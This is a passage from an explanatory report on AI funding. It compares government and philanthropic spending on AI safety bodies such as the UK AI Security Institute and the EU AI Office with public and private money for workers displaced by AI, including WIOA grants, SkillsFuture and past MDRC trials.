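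Only part of the $28 million would be for safety. The centre would test models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, but its stated aims also include faster innovation and American "marketplace dominance". In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

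The other three programmes in the table are smaller. The European Commission moved about €46.5 million from an existing digital programme to launch its AI Office in 2024. Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave.

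| Public body or programme | Budget | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £360 million over three or four years | $120–160 million |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at launch | $13–54 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million over about four years | $20 million |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $11 million in 2026 | $11 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | $7 million |
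| Total | | About $170–250 million |

The range for the AI Office is wide because the launch money could cover one year or be spread over the four years to 2027. The table leaves out the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and elsewhere, any Chinese spending, secret work by armed forces and intelligence agencies, and ordinary university grants. McAleese's highest estimate for academic safety research outside the effective altruist funders was $64 million a year, which would raise the total noticeably but leave it far below private giving.

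### Grants that mix public and private money

AISI's Alignment Project is hard to classify as either philanthropy or government spending. Besides the companies and charities already described, its backers include ARIA, the Australian government and Canada's main AI research charity. By February 2026 it had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If they shared the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000. Researchers also get computing power, and AISI's scientists advise them. The table does not list the project separately, because some of its money probably comes from budgets the table already includes.

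The US National Science Foundation ran a similar partnership. In 2023 it opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures partly funded. The programme offered up to $20 million, and its first awards came to $10.9 million. University researchers who had never heard of effective altruism could apply through a familiar agency, and its usual expert reviewers would judge their proposals.

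Partnerships like this also make it harder to separate government spending from philanthropy. McAleese listed $10 million from the National Science Foundation in 2024 as the only government money in his table. If that figure includes this programme, some of it came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

### Safety's share of public AI spending

Governments spend much more on developing and spreading AI than on making it safe. The £240 million for AISI was 12% of the £2 billion that Britain set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which SecurityBrief UK's *UK government launches GBP £500m Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) described as a fund for fast-growing British AI companies. Separately, UKRI, Britain's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or £400 million a year. Some of that will pay for research on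 explaining how AI systems reach their answers, which could help with safety.

The gap is wider in the United States. In July 2026 the US government promised $5 billion for AI in publicly funded science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is about 450 times CAISI's budget, though the $5 billion may cover several years. Total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027.

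A government body with a small budget can still have a lot of power. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A company with sales of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million, several times what all the bodies in the table spend in a year. Philanthropists can't compel a company to hand over documents, and neither can CAISI, which relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

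### Public money for workers

Governments call training, job-matching and hiring subsidies "active" labour-market policies, to distinguish them from unemployment benefits. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend an average of 0.41% of national income on them, according to the OECD's *Employment services*. Over a quarter of that pays for job centres and administration. In 2023 Denmark spent the most, about 1.5%, while the United States, Mexico, Chile and Iceland each spent less than 0.1%.

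The United States would spend more than $120 billion a year if it matched the OECD average. Its four best-known federal programmes received about $5 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. The amounts come from *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026*, a Senate Appropriations Committee summary by Democratic members of Congress.

| Programme | 2026 funding |
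|---|---|
| State grants under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) | $2.9 billion |
| Job Corps, residential training for young people | $1.76 billion |
| Registered apprenticeships | $285 million |
| YouthBuild, construction training for young people who left school early | $105 million |
| Total | $5.05 billion |

Denmark has only about six million people, but 1.5% of its GDP was about $6 billion in 2023. The American total excludes some smaller schemes and all spending from states' own funds.

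Public spending on training has been falling. The Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, found that OECD members' training budgets had shrunk by more than 30% since 2010, to 0.1% of national income. Sweden cut its training spending from nearly 1% of national income in 1992 to 0.06% in 2022. The committee argues in OECD (2025) that governments should spend more. Spending fell partly because unemployment was low and fewer people needed help, but countries that have closed courses would need time to reopen them.

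### The ratios

| Field | Public money per year | Philanthropic money per year | Philanthropic dollars per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $170–250 million | $1.2–1.8 billion | About 5–11 |
| Workers (four US programmes and six pledges) | $5.05 billion | $310–610 million | 0.06–0.12 |

The AI safety ratio is probably too high, because donors' figures for 2026 count multi-year grants in full, while the public figures are annual averages. If the grants last two years on average, philanthropists provide between two and five dollars for each public dollar. They would still be the main funders, which is unusual for research that matters to national security.

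The ratio for workers has the opposite problem, because it compares only philanthropic pledges that mention AI with public programmes for all kinds of jobseekers. Adding general workforce gifts, such as JPMorgan Chase's, would narrow the gap but not close it. The gap would widen much further if public spending included unemployment benefits, which cost American states tens of billions of dollars a year even in good times.

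### Would someone replaced by AI get help?

Karnofsky judged in 2016 that job losses were "somewhat less neglected" than AI risk, and he was right about public money. Whether the state already supports workers displaced by AI depends on how their jobs disappear.

An accounts clerk in Ohio whose employer replaces her with software can claim unemployment benefits of about half her old wage, up to a cap, for up to 26 weeks. A local job centre can use WIOA money to help her find work or pay for a course. If she goes back to college and her income is low enough, she may also get a Pell Grant of up to $7,395 for the year. She does not have to prove that AI took her job to get any of this support.

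A recent graduate who can't find a first office job because firms have stopped hiring juniors gets no unemployment benefit, because he has no recent wages on which to base a claim. A freelance translator whose clients now use AI for most of their documents may get nothing either. If AI reduces hiring and hours more than it causes layoffs, a system designed for layoffs will miss many of the people AI affects.

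Trade Adjustment Assistance would have helped any of the three only if foreign competition had caused their losses, and it has accepted nobody new since 2022. Politicians can also quickly shrink a scheme when eligibility depends on a particular cause. Officials approved 81% of applications in 1980 but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Leibenluft reports that the second Trump administration has proposed to finish winding the programme down.

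The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund has broader rules, and since 2021 it has covered large job losses from any cause, including automation. It pays part of the cost of training and job-search help, usually when one employer has cut at least 200 workers within a few months. If 300 small firms each cut one bookkeeper, those workers would normally not qualify. In 2024 EU governments lowered the fund's annual limit from €186 million to €30 million (both in 2018 prices). Even the low estimate for the six philanthropic pledges is several times the new limit.

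Singapore funds training before people lose their jobs. Its SkillsFuture programme gave every citizen aged 40 or over S$4,000 of course credit in 2024. Those who take approved full-time courses can also get up to S$3,000 a month for up to 24 months, a maximum of S$72,000 (roughly US$55,000). By comparison, All In for Jobs plans to spend $2,000 per person. Other countries have moved a little in Singapore's direction. The OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026) found that public programmes increasingly serve workers at risk of losing their jobs.

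### New programmes for AI displacement

Governments have started to respond specifically to AI, mostly with research and small adjustments. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the Labor Department to use existing discretionary money for rapid retraining of people whose jobs AI had eliminated, and called for a research hub on AI and the workforce. In January 2026 Britain set up a unit on AI and the future of work and promised AI skills training for 10 million workers by 2030. That training will mainly teach people to use AI, and is less suited to those whose occupation is disappearing.

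Researchers have proposed that governments do more. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends more frequent data on how firms use AI, and suggests exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" programme that could expand if job losses rose. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will eliminate is no reason to delay policies that would help workers now.

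Existing budgets would cover little of the need in a bad scenario. The Boston Consulting Group's upper estimate of 25 million American jobs lost over five years averages five million a year. Divided among that many people, the entire $2.9 billion in WIOA state grants would provide $580 each. Giving each of them an $8,000 place at a programme like Per Scholas would cost $40 billion a year, about 14 times the WIOA grants and 65–130 times the six pledges. If AI eliminates only 100,000 jobs a year, a place for each person would cost $800 million in total, well within the WIOA grants.

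Governments already support workers through ordinary unemployment, though less so in the United States than in Denmark, and it is unproven that they would do the same for workers who lose their jobs to AI. A donor who cares about neglectedness has little reason to pay for standard courses that a job centre would fund anyway. The gaps are in help for people who don't qualify for government support, and in plans for job losses much larger than any existing programme could handle.

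### Budgets that can shrink

Public money for workers is large but not secure. The House's fiscal 2027 spending bill would cut WIOA state grants by 62%, to $1.1 billion, according to *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The bill would eliminate the adult and youth portions of those grants and halve Job Corps, while slightly increasing money for apprenticeships. The Democrats oppose the bill, and their summary uses words such as "slashes", but its figures are easy to check against the bill's text.

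The grant for dislocated workers, the one most relevant to someone replaced by AI, would survive. Still, the cut of $1.8 billion a year is three to six times what the six pledges add. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 16 November, and the two chambers must agree before anything becomes law. Congress rejected a similar attempt at deep cuts the year before.

These numbers make advocacy look attractive. A 10% increase in WIOA grants would be worth $290 million a year, nearly as much as the low estimate for all six pledges. But American private foundations face a heavy tax on money they spend on lobbying, so they mostly fund research that others use in advocacy. Public charities are allowed to do a limited amount of lobbying.

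Visible private giving could also make cuts easier to defend, if politicians can point to a billion-dollar coalition. Nothing suggests that the pledges influenced the House bill. Donors could reduce the risk by making grants conditional on partner states maintaining their own training budgets.

### What private money can do beside the state

A foundation can try something a government can't yet justify to voters, and it can start sooner. Axios observed that philanthropy and local efforts looked likely to fund help for displaced workers before the federal government did. A trial is especially useful if it answers a question the state needs to settle before spending billions.

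In the 1980s, American politicians were arguing about whether welfare recipients should have to look for work or join a training scheme, and nobody had good evidence on whether such schemes raised earnings. The Ford Foundation offered money to MDRC, a research organisation, on condition that states matched it. The states assigned people at random to the new programmes or to a control group, and MDRC compared the two groups. The programmes produced modest but fairly consistent increases in employment and earnings, and several saved the government money.

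Congress used the findings when it wrote the Family Support Act of 1988, which required every state to run education, training and job-search programmes for welfare recipients. The law also ordered more randomised trials. Governors of both parties were already pressing for reform, so the research was not the only cause. But MDRC had tested programmes that states designed and ran, so officials knew they could operate them. The results also arrived while Congress was working on the bill.

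By contrast, private donors paid for a later trial in New York called Family Rewards, which the city's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, launched in 2007. It paid poor families for things such as children's school attendance, medical check-ups and parents' full-time work. The donors included the Rockefeller Foundation and Bloomberg's own charity. The trial used private money partly because taxpayers might have objected to paying people for what many thought they should do anyway. MDRC compared about 2,400 families who could earn the rewards with a similar number who couldn't.

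The families received an average of more than $8,700 each over three years, and fewer of them were poor while the payments lasted. But the rewards did little for most children's schoolwork or for parents' employment, and the city did not take over the programme. Donors and the federal government later paid for a revised trial in the Bronx and Memphis, but that did not lead to a permanent scheme either. The donors' money was still useful, because it let the city learn that the idea was disappointing without committing public money to it for decades.

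The lesson for RAISE US and the OpenAI Foundation is to agree with a state in advance what result would persuade it to adopt a programme, and who would then pay. Paying for data could be cheaper than running a trial. A quarterly survey of which firms have replaced staff with AI might cost a few million dollars and help every state decide whether to expand its training budget, but statistical agencies can take years to add new questions.

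In AI safety the roles are partly reversed, because private donors pay for most of the field and governments contribute access and legal authority. Philanthropists can offer higher salaries than a ministry, fund research that criticises the government, and support a new group within weeks. A public institute can test a model before release and brief ministers on classified threats. When donors pay outside researchers to develop a better test for dangerous abilities, AISI or the EU AI Office can run that test on models the researchers may never see.

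The AISI budget for outside research is small by philanthropic standards. The institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding, while Coefficient Giving committed eight times as much to Resolution alone. Governments could not replace donors' money from their present budgets, and although donors could pay the institute's researchers if governments withdrew, they could not give them the institute's official standing.
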